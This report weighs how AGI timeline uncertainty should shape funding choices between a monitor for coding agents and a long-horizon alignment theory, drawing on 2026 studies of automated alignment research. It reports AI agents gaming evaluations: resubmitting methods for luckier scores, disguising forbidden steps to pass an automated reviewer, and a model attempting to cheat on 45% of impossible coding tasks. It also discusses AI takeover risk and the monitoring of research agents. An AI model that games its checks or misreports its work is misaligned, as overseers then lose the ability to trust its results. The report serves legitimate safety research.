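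AI companies already run into such limits. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic found that human code review became the constraint once its Claude models were writing most of the code. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that stay slow limit how much you gain by speeding up the rest. If steps that take a fifth of a project's time never get faster, speeding up the rest can make the whole project at most five times as fast.

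### What AI researchers managed in 2026

The best evidence that AI can do alignment research comes from problems where a computer can score the answer. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents were given ten known failures of language models to fix, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with harmful requests). Two of the three authors belong to Anthropic or its fellows programme, and the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

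Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate evaluator scored the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks and rejected it if it had become significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and they never saw the test questions.

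For each failure, Chen and colleagues also held out one benchmark that the agents didn't know existed. The agents' top method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety wrote 30 ideas for seven of the failures, taking up to eight hours each. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people submitted ideas without seeing how they scored, while the agents could choose the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Because the scores were noisy, the top one was partly luck. The result is therefore better evidence about cost than about whether the agents had better ideas. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run and a human researcher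 $150, so trying many ideas has become very cheap where a reliable score exists.

In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the somewhat more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it raised that version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that produced the score, so the result may overstate how well its method works. The audit also covered only the ten failures.

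*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research questions that had no score to improve. The questions were the central ones from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One paper was on controlling the personas of language models, and the other was on detecting when a table of data differs from a model's usual data. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage, processors for its experiments and access to the web. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

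Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled all the engineering, including reviewing literature, running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken software. They failed mainly at judgement. They began with hypotheses much like the human authors' early ideas, then dropped them after weak tests on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five.

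AI reviewers found many of the flaws that the human experts later criticised. The agents responded by adding caveats to their conclusions instead of running the better experiments they needed. Neither agent fundamentally changed its approach after the first ten hours, and each finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, so the problems weren't limited to one model. But the test covered only two questions. The graders had already answered both in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test stronger models on more papers, which could quickly change these findings.

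Both groups used Claude Opus 4.8, so the underlying model can't explain why one set of agents did so much better. Much of the gap probably comes from whether the agents had a score to improve. The funder can score a monitor by counting the violations it catches and the false alarms it raises, so AI may soon be able to do a good part of that team's work. The mathematician has no such score for her progress toward a theory, so AI is less likely to replace her soon, but she also can't count on it to finish the theory.

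### How much AI speeds up whole companies

A company can give agents a lot of work without doubling its pace. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had, by its own measurements, reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

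That doesn't make research four times as fast. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people still chose which ideas to pursue. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such figures, because the work hardest to automate becomes the bottleneck and experiments need computing power. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

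Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an Anthropic index that rates the company's AI research and development work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. By that measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, though none was fully autonomous. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, which outsiders can't easily check.

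The company's own risk assessments were more modest. In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers, and that the model was below its threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. A later assessment put Claude Mythos 5.1 well below the capability of Anthropic's researchers and engineers. These judgements are compatible with the index, because an AI can lead many tasks while people still do the ones that limit progress.

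AI can also speed up research without replacing researchers. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February case that the risk from automated research was low and found it inadequately supported. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

The 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues later attributed to AI at Anthropic is close to one of the doublings in the illustration. But it describes all AI development at one company, and much of that work produces results that can be clearly scored. Theoretical alignment research could be getting much less help from AI. The funder can't yet tell from these figures how quickly the mathematician's work will speed up.

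### Results that people cannot check

Fast research is useful only if someone can tell whether it is right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that automated research could wrongly convince people that a dangerous AI is safe, even if no agent tries to deceive them.

One worry is that AI researchers will do badly on tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. An example is deciding what a laboratory test of honesty implies about a far more capable AI in the real world. Developers train agents partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones reviewers don't notice. Some may also be unlike human mistakes. For example, an agent writing a test of scheming might choose a file name that reveals the test's purpose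 to the model being tested, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. Agents can also produce far more research than people have time to check.

Combining the results of AI-written studies is hard too, because the studies may share the same errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Ten AI-written studies all find it safe, and each had a 50% chance of missing the danger if there was one. If their errors are independent, the chance that the model is unsafe falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 20% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and would miss any danger, the chance that the model is unsafe is still about 17%. Agents that share a model and training data are especially likely to share assumptions.

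In most fields, later experiments expose such errors. Bowkis and colleagues fear that in alignment a developer might deploy a dangerous system before that happens. This is a reason for caution, though they don't measure how often AI research contains more hidden errors than human research. The concern also applies to some parts of the mathematician's project more than others. Checking a mathematical proof is one of their examples of a task with a clear answer, so AI could safely do much of the proving. People would still have to judge whether her definition of a goal fits real learning systems.

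Agents may also cheat. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, but some agents disguised a forbidden step to get it past the automated reviewer. None of the final results came from a cheating attempt. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in their runs.

The rate on harder work could be much higher. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. A problem that people have failed to solve for years may look much like an impossible task to an agent. Chen and colleagues also caution that their agents weren't trying hard to escape detection.

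The funder can postpone only some alignment work. She needs some assurance about AI researchers before she relies on their alignment results, and people can't leave the work of getting that assurance entirely to the same AI researchers. The monitor could help by watching research agents too.

### What an unfinished agenda is worth

The delay calculation counts early human work only as labour that AI can later replace. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a 2025 forum post, argues that early work can also guide future AI researchers. People could give an AI a research agenda to follow even if they had no hope of finishing it themselves in time. Without such agendas, they would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about which research matters.

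On this view, a line of research has handover value even if AGI arrives long before human researchers could finish it, because the better people understand the research, the better they can direct an AI to continue it. Partial progress in the last months before AI takes over research could therefore be valuable. The argument doesn't depend on giving long timelines much weight. It applies most to agent foundations and decision theory, because interpretability of language models and work on controlling AI are more likely to become useful soon in their own right.

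The August experiment offers some support, because the published literature strongly shaped what the agents tried. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following an approach published in 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from a run on sycophancy, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 29.4%. There was only one run of each kind, so the difference could be partly chance.

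In a more direct test, however, Chen and colleagues gave 30 runs a human-written idea to start from and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups performed about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

This is some evidence that a quick suggestion from an expert adds little. The funder can learn much less from it about a six-year theory. Both groups of agents had read the same literature, so both already benefited from earlier human work, and the benchmarks gave them a goal. In agent foundations, deciding what to aim for is a large part of the problem. The effect of an idea that someone wrote up in a day is also a poor guide to the effect of years of recorded progress and failure.

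In a reply to the 2025 post, Charbel-Raphaël argued that short timelines probably make long-horizon research about ten times less useful in practice. He granted that a half-finished paper on decision theory is better than nothing, but asked how much better, and what else could be done with the time. Time spent on the paper can't go to monitoring, the alignment of current models or policy. The tenfold figure is a guess, but he is right about this trade-off. For the mathematician's project to be justified, the value of handing it over unfinished would have to make up whatever gap remains between it and the alternative project after allowing for the chance that she finishes in time.

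His next objection was that current agent foundations research might point the wrong way. Future AI systems could then inherit and entrench bad ideas, so it might be better to give them less guidance but of higher quality, perhaps about methods or ways to verify results. The way agents followed the literature in August makes this more plausible. They sometimes switched training methods, for jailbreaks and for concealed uncertainty, when another method scored better. But an agent continuing a theory of goals would have no such score to check its work against. In the tests by Kirgis and colleagues, agents without a score persisted with unpromising approaches even when reviewers criticised them.

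Charbel-Raphaël also suspected motivated reasoning, since researchers who have invested in long theoretical projects would welcome a reason to continue. That doesn't show the argument is false, but the argument applies to nearly any unfinished research, so the funder can't use it to choose which agenda to support. She could ask the mathematician what an AI would do differently after reading her notes, and then ask the same question of someone whose career doesn't depend on the answer.

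Other replies asked whether anyone would use AI to continue the agenda. One commenter thought AI companies' leaders would decide what their agents work on, so researchers should build credibility with those leaders now. Another disagreed, because outside researchers can direct publicly available models themselves. That depends on companies selling access to their best models and outsiders being able to afford enough computing power, which other commenters doubted.

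Safety research gets a small share of the computing power inside companies. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. Of the computing power used for research carried out by AI itself, 12% went to safety. Anthropic calls these figures conservative, because it classed work as capability research when it advanced safety and capability equally. Even so, the mathematician's agenda would have to compete with every other safety project for that share.

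### How to measure handover value

Handover value is how much more AI researchers would achieve with the unfinished work than without it. Bowkis and colleagues propose a test that comes close to measuring this. Experimenters would give an agent the notes, code and meeting records from a completed project, up to some point before it ended, and compare how well the agent and people continue the project. The project has to be more recent than the agent's training data, which might otherwise include the results.

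The test also needs agents that start without the notes, so that the funder can measure how much the notes help. The funder could add this to the method that Kirgis and colleagues used with unpublished papers. One agent would get only the research question, and another would also get the authors' notes from halfway through the project. A third would instead get the question with notes on an approach that the authors later abandoned, without a warning that it had failed. Experts who didn't know which agent had which material would grade the results. If the second agent did much better than the first, that would be good evidence that handing over notes is useful. If the third did worse than the first, Charbel-Raphaël would be right to worry about passing on wrong ideas.

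Ten projects with three agents each would cost at most $90,000 in model usage, at the allowance of $3,000 per run. The same money would pay for 600 hours of human research at the rate in the August experiment, though the funder would also need processors and the graders' time. The larger problem is that the test would use ordinary machine learning projects that people had managed to finish, so a good result would carry over only in part to the mathematician's theory.

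The mathematician could run an easier test on her own notes. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few informative results, and a second agent try to predict the original conclusions from those results alone. She could similarly hold back the outcomes of some of her attempts, give an agent the rest of her notes, and see whether it predicts which attempts failed and why. If it does no better than an agent without the notes, she probably hasn't written down what she has learned.

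The 2026 results also suggest that she should write down why attractive ideas failed, which could help agents more than a list of promising ideas. Agents already produce first hypotheses much like those of human experts, but they were bad at deciding how strong a test has to be and when to abandon an approach. Working code and data are easy to pass on. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, given the original code and data, AI systems could reproduce about 20% of the published results in one benchmark in 2024 and nearly all of them fifteen months later.

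Some commenters on the 2025 post made similar points. One thought the most important things to have ready for AI researchers were a way to verify an approach and information about whether it could ultimately work. Another gave the example of research on ageing, where much of the work is tracking slow changes for years. An AI could analyse the data very quickly, but only if people had started collecting it in time.

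## How much weight to give short and long timelines

The calculations so far assume that a usable result is equally valuable whether AGI arrives in 2034 or 2060. On Ord's March distribution, for example, the mathematician's theory kept 71% of its value because it had a 71% chance of being ready in time. But a person-year of work may achieve more if AGI arrives while few people have prepared for it, or less if the situation is already hopeless. Leverage is the expected impact of a unit of effort, given that AGI arrives at a certain time. The funder should weight each arrival date by its probability multiplied by its leverage.

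Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving early and an 80% chance of arriving late, but a person-year of work achieves three times as much if it arrives early. A project that helps only in the early case is then worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, and one that helps only in the late case is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If a person-year achieved five times as much in the early case, the first project would be worth 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 and would be the better choice, despite an 80% chance of being useless.

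### Why early scenarios may deserve extra weight

In 2015, almost everyone in the field thought AI was much more likely to come late than soon. Cotton-Barratt argued that they might still be neglecting the early scenarios. If human-level AI arrived within 20 years, people would have had little time to work on safety, so an extra hour of work would add more than if AI arrived in 20 to 70 years. It was also easier to see what would help in the near future. Finally, only people working at that time could address the early risks, while many others would get a chance to work on the later ones.

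His simplest model values a little extra work on a scenario at *p* × *m*, where *p* is the probability of the scenario and *m* is the chance that the extra work solves the problem. With logarithmic returns, *m* is proportional to *n*/*r*. Here *r* is all the work people will do before they need the answer, and *n* is the relevance of work done today, which nearsightedness reduces. The value of work for early AI, divided by the value of work for later AI, is then

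(*p*₁/*p*₂) × (*n*₁/*n*₂) × (*r*₂/*r*₁)

where 1 stands for early and 2 for later. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of the three ratios from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. Work for early AI therefore came out about three times as valuable, even though later AI was four and a half times as likely.

The individual estimates varied so much that multiplying the lowest answers to each question gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that using a different person's estimates could reverse the conclusion.

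Cotton-Barratt also built a second model in which work attracts more work. If someone increases the total effort on a problem by 1%, the total stays 1% higher from then on. With logarithmic returns, that 1% is worth the same whenever AI arrives, so the early scenario loses its main advantage. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already had, and the median estimate was that later AI had received three times as much. This gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work for later AI about one and a half times as valuable. He made the two models err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

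His 20 years end in 2035, and many forecasters now expect AGI before then, but the same reasoning applies to a choice between 2028 and 2038. If the total work on alignment grows by 20% a year, it will be about six times as large by 2038 as by 2028. Direct work for 2028 would then be worth as much as direct work for 2038 even if AGI were only a sixth as likely to arrive in 2028. With 10% growth, the total would be 2.6 times as large. This favours the monitor over the theory, although *r* covers only work on the same problem. If hardly anyone else studies how learning systems keep their goals, the mathematician's contribution could still be a large share of the total in 2038.

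### What success would be worth

Cotton-Barratt's models assume that solving the problem is equally valuable in both scenarios. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) drops that assumption and separates two ways to improve the long-term future. The first is to reduce the risk that AI takes over. This is worth the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover, so it achieves much less if a dictator then controls the world. The second is to improve that future, for example by preventing a coup carried out with AI. This is worth the improvement multiplied by the chance that there is no takeover.

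In a Forethought note, Mia and Will consider three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They each estimated the chance that a world without a takeover would avoid each of four other ways of losing most of the future's value. Each estimate assumes that the world has avoided the dangers in the rows above it.

| What has to go right | Mia: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | Will: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
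|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly everything | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great-power war or engineered pandemic | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Enough of the people with power have good enough values | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| Those values survive reflection and bargaining with others | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
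| Value of the future, as the note gives it | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

The future is worth 1.29 times as much if automation comes in 2035 rather than 2027 on Mia's estimates, and 1.54 times as much on Will's. If both dates were equally likely, work aimed at 2027 would have to reduce takeover risk by at least 29% more than work aimed at 2035 to be the better choice on Mia's estimates, and by at least 54% more on Will's.

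Both authors rank 2035 above 2027 largely because they expect very early automation to lead to a sudden jump in capabilities, which a small group in the United States could use to seize power. They rank it above 2045 because China is more likely to lead by then, and they think a Chinese lead would make extreme concentration of power more likely. Mia's four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, so the drop in her results after 2035 should be a little smaller than the one in the note.

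Forethought warns that these numbers are fragile. The authors initially expected later automation to be better, but came to think that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put 2027 first. They describe several of Mia's entries as "illegible guesses". Mia's estimate of the value of the future after automation in 2027 is also almost five times Will's, mostly because they disagree about people's values. With inputs this uncertain, a ratio of 1.29 is hard to tell apart from 1. The authors give more importance to their conceptual point that the value of preventing a takeover depends on what would happen next.

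The note gives researchers and funders different advice. Experienced people who can start direct work immediately should probably concentrate on the next few years, because if AGI comes soon, skilled labour will be scarce and there will be more risk to reduce. Funders should plan for a date closer to 2035. It would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well by the end of 2027, and a slower transition might let them pay for large numbers of human-level AI researchers under human control.

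For people trying to improve the future rather than prevent a takeover, Forethought tentatively suggests planning for about 2045. It expects the risk of takeover to be lower by then, so their work would be more likely to make a difference. This could be wrong if today's AI, which learns from human writing, is unusually easy to align. People now working on safety may also have less influence over whoever is building AI in 2045.

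This funder's position is closer to that of Forethought's researchers than to that of its funders, because the monitor's team could use her six person-years at once and she doesn't have to spend billions in a hurry. She also has to supply the probabilities of each timeline, which Forethought deliberately leaves out. If she thinks automation is twice as likely around 2027 as around 2035, then even on Will's estimates she should favor the later date only if she could reduce takeover risk by at least 30% more in that case.

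### How fast to spend the money

A funder with a large endowment must also decide how much to spend each year. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money available for AI risk and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. The funder can spend on research or on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest.

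Spending builds up stocks of research and influence, though doubling a year's spending adds much less than twice as much. Both stocks also lose value over time. Cook guessed that research loses about 3% a year, while influence loses half its value in about 2.8 years as other companies overtake the ones the funder knows. Influence also becomes more expensive as more people compete for it. Together, the two stocks determine how prepared the world is.

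As preparedness increases, the chance of success stays low at first, then rises steeply, then levels off near 100%. The best plan maximises the chance of success averaged over all the dates when AGI might arrive, with later successes counting slightly less because another catastrophe could come first. The table gives the best average annual spending for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's capital.

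| Difficulty (chance of success if AGI had come in 2022) | Median AGI date 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (25%) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium (10%) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard (4%) | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is near, but slower spending if it is far away. A funder with little time left has to move up the curve quickly, while one with more time can let the money grow until it is enough to reach the steep part. If the problem is hard and the median date for AGI is 2050, the pace hardly matters, since the best plan does only 1.6% better than spending a constant 4% a year.

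Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders, who were then spending at most 3% a year, should spend more. But their model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook said he had spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". He assumed that the community's capital was growing by 20% a year. More than half of the $32.3 billion behind that estimate was Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, and his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed weeks after the study came out. Without his money, growth since 2015 would have been about 6% a year. Slower growth lowers the best spending rate, though in their tests that rate stayed above what funders were spending. When Cook later allowed for uncertainty in nearly all the inputs, the best constant rate was 4–6% a year.

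Michael Dickens had used a simpler model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*. In it, a funder decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research and how much to invest, without knowing when AGI will come or how much research it will take to make it safe. With a median AGI date of 2050, the best spending rate peaks at 3% a year. If the median is ten years away, the best rate is 5% a year for the first decade. If it is 100 years away, the best rate is zero for the first 50 years and about 1% a year after that.

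Both models therefore support spending faster when AGI is closer, but the gap between 5% and 35% is large. Part of it comes from what money is worth after AGI arrives. Dickens's funder can still do good with leftover money, so she has a reason to save some. In an earlier draft, leftover money had no value, and the best plan spent much more each decade, sometimes everything. Leftover money also has no value to Cook and Corlouer's funder. It makes sense to settle whether leftover money will have value before using either model. Neither model can help in choosing between the monitor and the theory, because both treat all research as interchangeable.

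### The wager on long timelines

Someone who expects AGI soon might still prepare for a late arrival because they think nothing can be done about an early one. This choice can be justified if the benefit of preparedness follows an S-shaped curve. In the illustration below, an early arrival is 90% likely, a late one is 10% likely, and each unit of preparedness added moves the world the same distance along the same curve in either case.

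| Chance of success without the extra unit | Gain if AGI is early | Gain if AGI is late | Gains weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% if early, 27% if late | 0.06 points | 23 points | 0.05 early, 2.3 late |
| 0.03% if early, 0.25% if late | 0.06 points | 0.4 points | 0.05 early, 0.04 late |
| 5% if early, 27% if late | 7 points | 23 points | 6.5 early, 2.3 late |

In the first row, preparing for the unlikely late arrival is about 45 times as valuable as preparing for an early one. The wager fails in the second row because the extra years don't bring the world near the steep part of the curve, and in the third because the early case is bad but not hopeless.

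Cook and Corlouer found that saving for a late arrival was only occasionally the best plan when AGI was likely to come soon. In their example, the median date is 2030 and the chance of success would be 0.1% if AGI arrived immediately. For saving to be best, success must also become much more likely at a level of preparedness the funder can reach within a few decades, and the risk of another catastrophe before then must be low. Influence must also stay fairly cheap or not matter much. If any of these conditions fails, the case for waiting weakens or disappears.

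They also found cases that favor the opposite bet, where a funder who expects AGI around 2050 should spend quickly now. This happens when research can't make up for a lack of influence, and influence either fades fast or soon becomes expensive. They thought this bet deserved more study because a funder can make it only while influence is still affordable.

With logarithmic returns, the wager can't assume that the early scenario is hopeless, because the first units of work always achieve the most. The S-curve fits someone who believes she knows roughly how much preparation the world needs, while the logarithmic curve fits someone who doesn't know even the order of magnitude. A funder who calls the early scenario hopeless is therefore claiming to know a lot about how hard alignment is. If she thinks there is even a modest chance that alignment is fairly easy, an early arrival may be closer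 to the third row than the first.

### Who hedges too little

Ord thinks the right advice depends on who it is for. He wants governments, civil society and academics to hedge more against early AI, giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify. He expects many ministers to treat uncertainty as permission to pick whichever timeline suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

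By contrast, he thinks people who already work on making the AI transition go well hedge strongly against AGI arriving early, and may even be betting on it. He isn't sure, because the full mix of work is hard to know. He worries that they neglect projects that take five years or more, such as founding a field or building an organisation. His example is Giving What We Can, which he and Will MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage donations to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have since joined. The example shows how much a long project can achieve, but a single success can't establish how often that happens.

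Ord also expects the world to change a great deal by 2035. Other companies may lead AI, China may be ahead on chips, and high unemployment may make strict regulation popular. People planning for that world should rely less on the details of the present and avoid claims that would discredit them if AGI came late. In an interview summarised in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80,000 Hours, 2026), he says the risk of being overtaken by AI might cut a five-year project's expected value by a fifth or even a half, but this wouldn't matter much if the project were otherwise 10 or 100 times as valuable as the alternative. He adds that feeling like a "chump" when AI overtakes a project doesn't prove that starting it was a mistake. That is true, but a tenfold advantage is a lot to assume about a project that may well fail.

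In a forum reply to Ord's essay, one commenter agreed that timelines should be broad but argued that most people should still focus on short ones. They put the chance that AI fully automates AI research within two and a half years at perhaps 25%. They also expected work aimed at early AI to remain useful if AI came late, and thought work aimed at late AI would be less useful if AI came early. The funder's two projects seem to fit this. Lessons from a monitor built in 2027 could improve the monitors of 2035, but a theory due in 2033 would exist only as unfinished notes in 2028. But the commenter gave no data, and a monitor designed around today's agents may not transfer well if developers change how they build them.

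Another commenter disputed Ord's view that the safety community is already hedging well, and thought the community put too much effort into solving alignment, which is less likely to succeed if time is short, and too little into gaining more time. On that view, someone who expects AGI soon should consider supporting a slowdown before choosing between the monitor and the theory.

### Whether timelines should change the research at all

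In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2022), alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that most of the debate over timelines shouldn't affect what researchers work on. He estimated that implementing, testing and deploying the best alignment idea available at any given time would take at most about 18 months. If AGI is further away than that, in his view, researchers should look for better ideas and a deeper understanding, whether it is 10 years away or 100. For recruitment and training, he put the threshold at about five years, because a talented newcomer may need three to five years of study before making important progress.

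Daniel Paleka objected in the comments that researchers need timelines to decide which kind of AI to study. He argued that if AGI comes within ten years, it will probably resemble current models, but interpretability methods made for those models might fail completely on a later design. Wentworth agreed that the design matters a great deal, but thought researchers should investigate it directly instead of inferring it from timelines.

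Another commenter argued that some research, such as defining agency, pays off only after a long time and so is worth starting only if timelines are long enough. Wentworth mostly disagreed. He thinks the foundational work that matters usually solves a problem holding up many approaches, so it starts to help before the whole programme is finished. He doubts that work that doesn't address such a shared bottleneck is on the right path at all. The mathematician can therefore ask who else could use her first partial result. If nobody could, Wentworth's argument gives her no reason to expect the work to pay off on short timelines.

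When Wentworth wrote, most people estimating timelines were, by his account, very confident that AI wouldn't take off within 18 months. The November 2026 forecasts have AI outperforming the best human researchers between July 2027 and mid-2028, about 18 months away or less. For anyone who takes those forecasts seriously, timelines now matter under Wentworth's rule, and some researchers should be putting the best existing ideas into practice. For someone with a median forecast of 2038, his original advice still mostly holds.

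### What each view would have the reader do

| View | A funder | A researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton-Barratt | Give early AI more money than its probability suggests, and prepare for later AI mainly by helping the field grow | Work directly on early risks, unless an exceptional opportunity for later ones comes up |
| Forethought | Plan for about 2035 when spending large sums to prevent a takeover | Start direct work for the next few years now, or plan for about 2045 if the aim is a better future |
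| Cook and Corlouer | Spend more than 3% of capital a year, and much more if AGI is near | Build influence with developers as well as doing research |
| Dickens | Spend about 3–5% a year if AGI is likely within a few decades | Recruit and train others first if that multiplies later labour |
| Ord | Support some projects that need five years or more | Keep a rare long-term opportunity even though AI may arrive first |
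| johnswentworth | Invest in training people if AGI is more than five years away | Seek better understanding, unless AGI may be about 18 months away |

A funder could follow several rows at once, since how fast she spends needn't determine which projects she picks. But the rows conflict over whether to fund the mathematician. Ord's advice supports the mathematician if the theory would be many times as valuable as the monitor, while Cotton-Barratt's first model favours work that is ready early. The funder can partly test the case for the monitor by asking the companies that run coding agents what they would do differently if it raised an alarm. If they would ignore it, six person-years spent on the monitor would achieve little even if AGI arrived next year.

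## A worked comparison of two research projects

The formula at the start of the report multiplied single numbers, but most of them depend on when AGI arrives. A monitor built for today's coding agents should still be useful in two years and will probably be obsolete in fifteen, while the mathematician's theory can't help anyone for seven. The funder should therefore work out each project's value separately for early, middle and late arrival, then add the results:

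expected value = *s* × *B* × the sum over scenarios of (*p* × *u* × *c*)

Here *p* is the probability of a scenario, and *u* is the chance that, in that scenario, the project finishes before the deadline and developers can use the result. As before, *s* is the chance of success and *c* is the share that nobody else would have supplied. In this version, *s* and the benefit of success, *B*, stay outside the sum on the assumption that they are the same whenever AGI arrives.

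### The projects in numbers

Every input in this comparison is an invented illustration.

| Illustrative input | AGI within 3 years | AGI in 3 to 10 years | AGI later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the scenario | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Monitor finished and usable | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Theory finished and usable | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Share of the monitor's benefit others would supply | 30% | 30% | 30% |
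| Share of the theory's benefit others would supply | none | 50% | 80% |

The monitor has a 50% chance of success, and its benefit is set at 1 as the unit of comparison. The theory has a benefit of 20 and a 10% chance of success, the figure for a young agenda that goes from 6 to 12 person-years of work. I put the chance that a successful theory is used in time at 0.2. That is not especially pessimistic, because in the middle scenario AGI arrives after year seven a little less than half the time, and even then the theory has to fit the real systems at a price developers will pay.

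Suppose first that nobody else would do either project. The monitor is then worth

0.5 × 1 × (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.215

and the theory is worth

0.1 × 20 × (0.3 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.40.

The theory looks almost twice as good as the monitor, even though it will probably fail and is worthless if AGI comes early. Subtracting what others would supply reduces the monitor to 0.151 and the theory to 0.128, which puts the monitor ahead. The theory loses so much because it pays off only if AGI is several years away, which would give other people, or AI researchers, time to do the same work.

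This result assumes that an unfinished theory has no value. If AGI came early and AI researchers could make some use of the mathematician's notes, the projects would tie if the notes had an expected value of 0.075 in that scenario. If the notes have the same 10% chance of leading anywhere, they would need to provide about 4% of the theory's full benefit when they do. If they would help even when the theory itself was going to fail, 0.4% of the full benefit would be enough.

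Shorter timelines strongly favor the monitor. If the probabilities of the three scenarios are 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, the monitor is worth 0.208 and the theory 0.074. The notes would have to preserve about 11% of the full benefit for the theory to match the monitor.

The funder may also think that success is worth more if AGI arrives in the middle period. Weighting that scenario by 1.3, roughly the ratio from one of the two sets of estimates in the Forethought note, gives 0.167 for the monitor and 0.152 for the theory in the base case, which narrows the gap but leaves the monitor ahead. Using the same set of estimates for the late scenario would also reduce its weight to about two-thirds, giving 0.164 for the monitor and 0.136 for the theory.

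### Which inputs decide the answer

In the base case the monitor is ahead by only 18%, so modest changes to the inputs can reverse the order. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Input | Illustrative value | Value at which the projects tie | How firm the value is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of AGI within 3 years | 30% | 24% | Ord's March distribution gives 10%, and the November forecasts imply well over 30% |
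| Theory's chance of success | 10% | 12% | Earlier examples ran from under 1% to 13.5% |
| Theory's benefit | 20 | 23.5 | A guess |
| Share of the theory others would supply if AGI is late | 80% | 71% | Depends on how good AI researchers become |
| Monitor's chance of success | 50% | 43% | The team's record helps |
| Share of the monitor others would supply | 30% | 40% | Companies can say what they plan to build |
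| Value kept by an unfinished theory if AGI is early | 0 | 4% | Nobody has measured it for work like this |
| Weight on the middle scenario | 1 | 1.9 | Forethought's two sets of estimates give about 1.3 and 1.5 |

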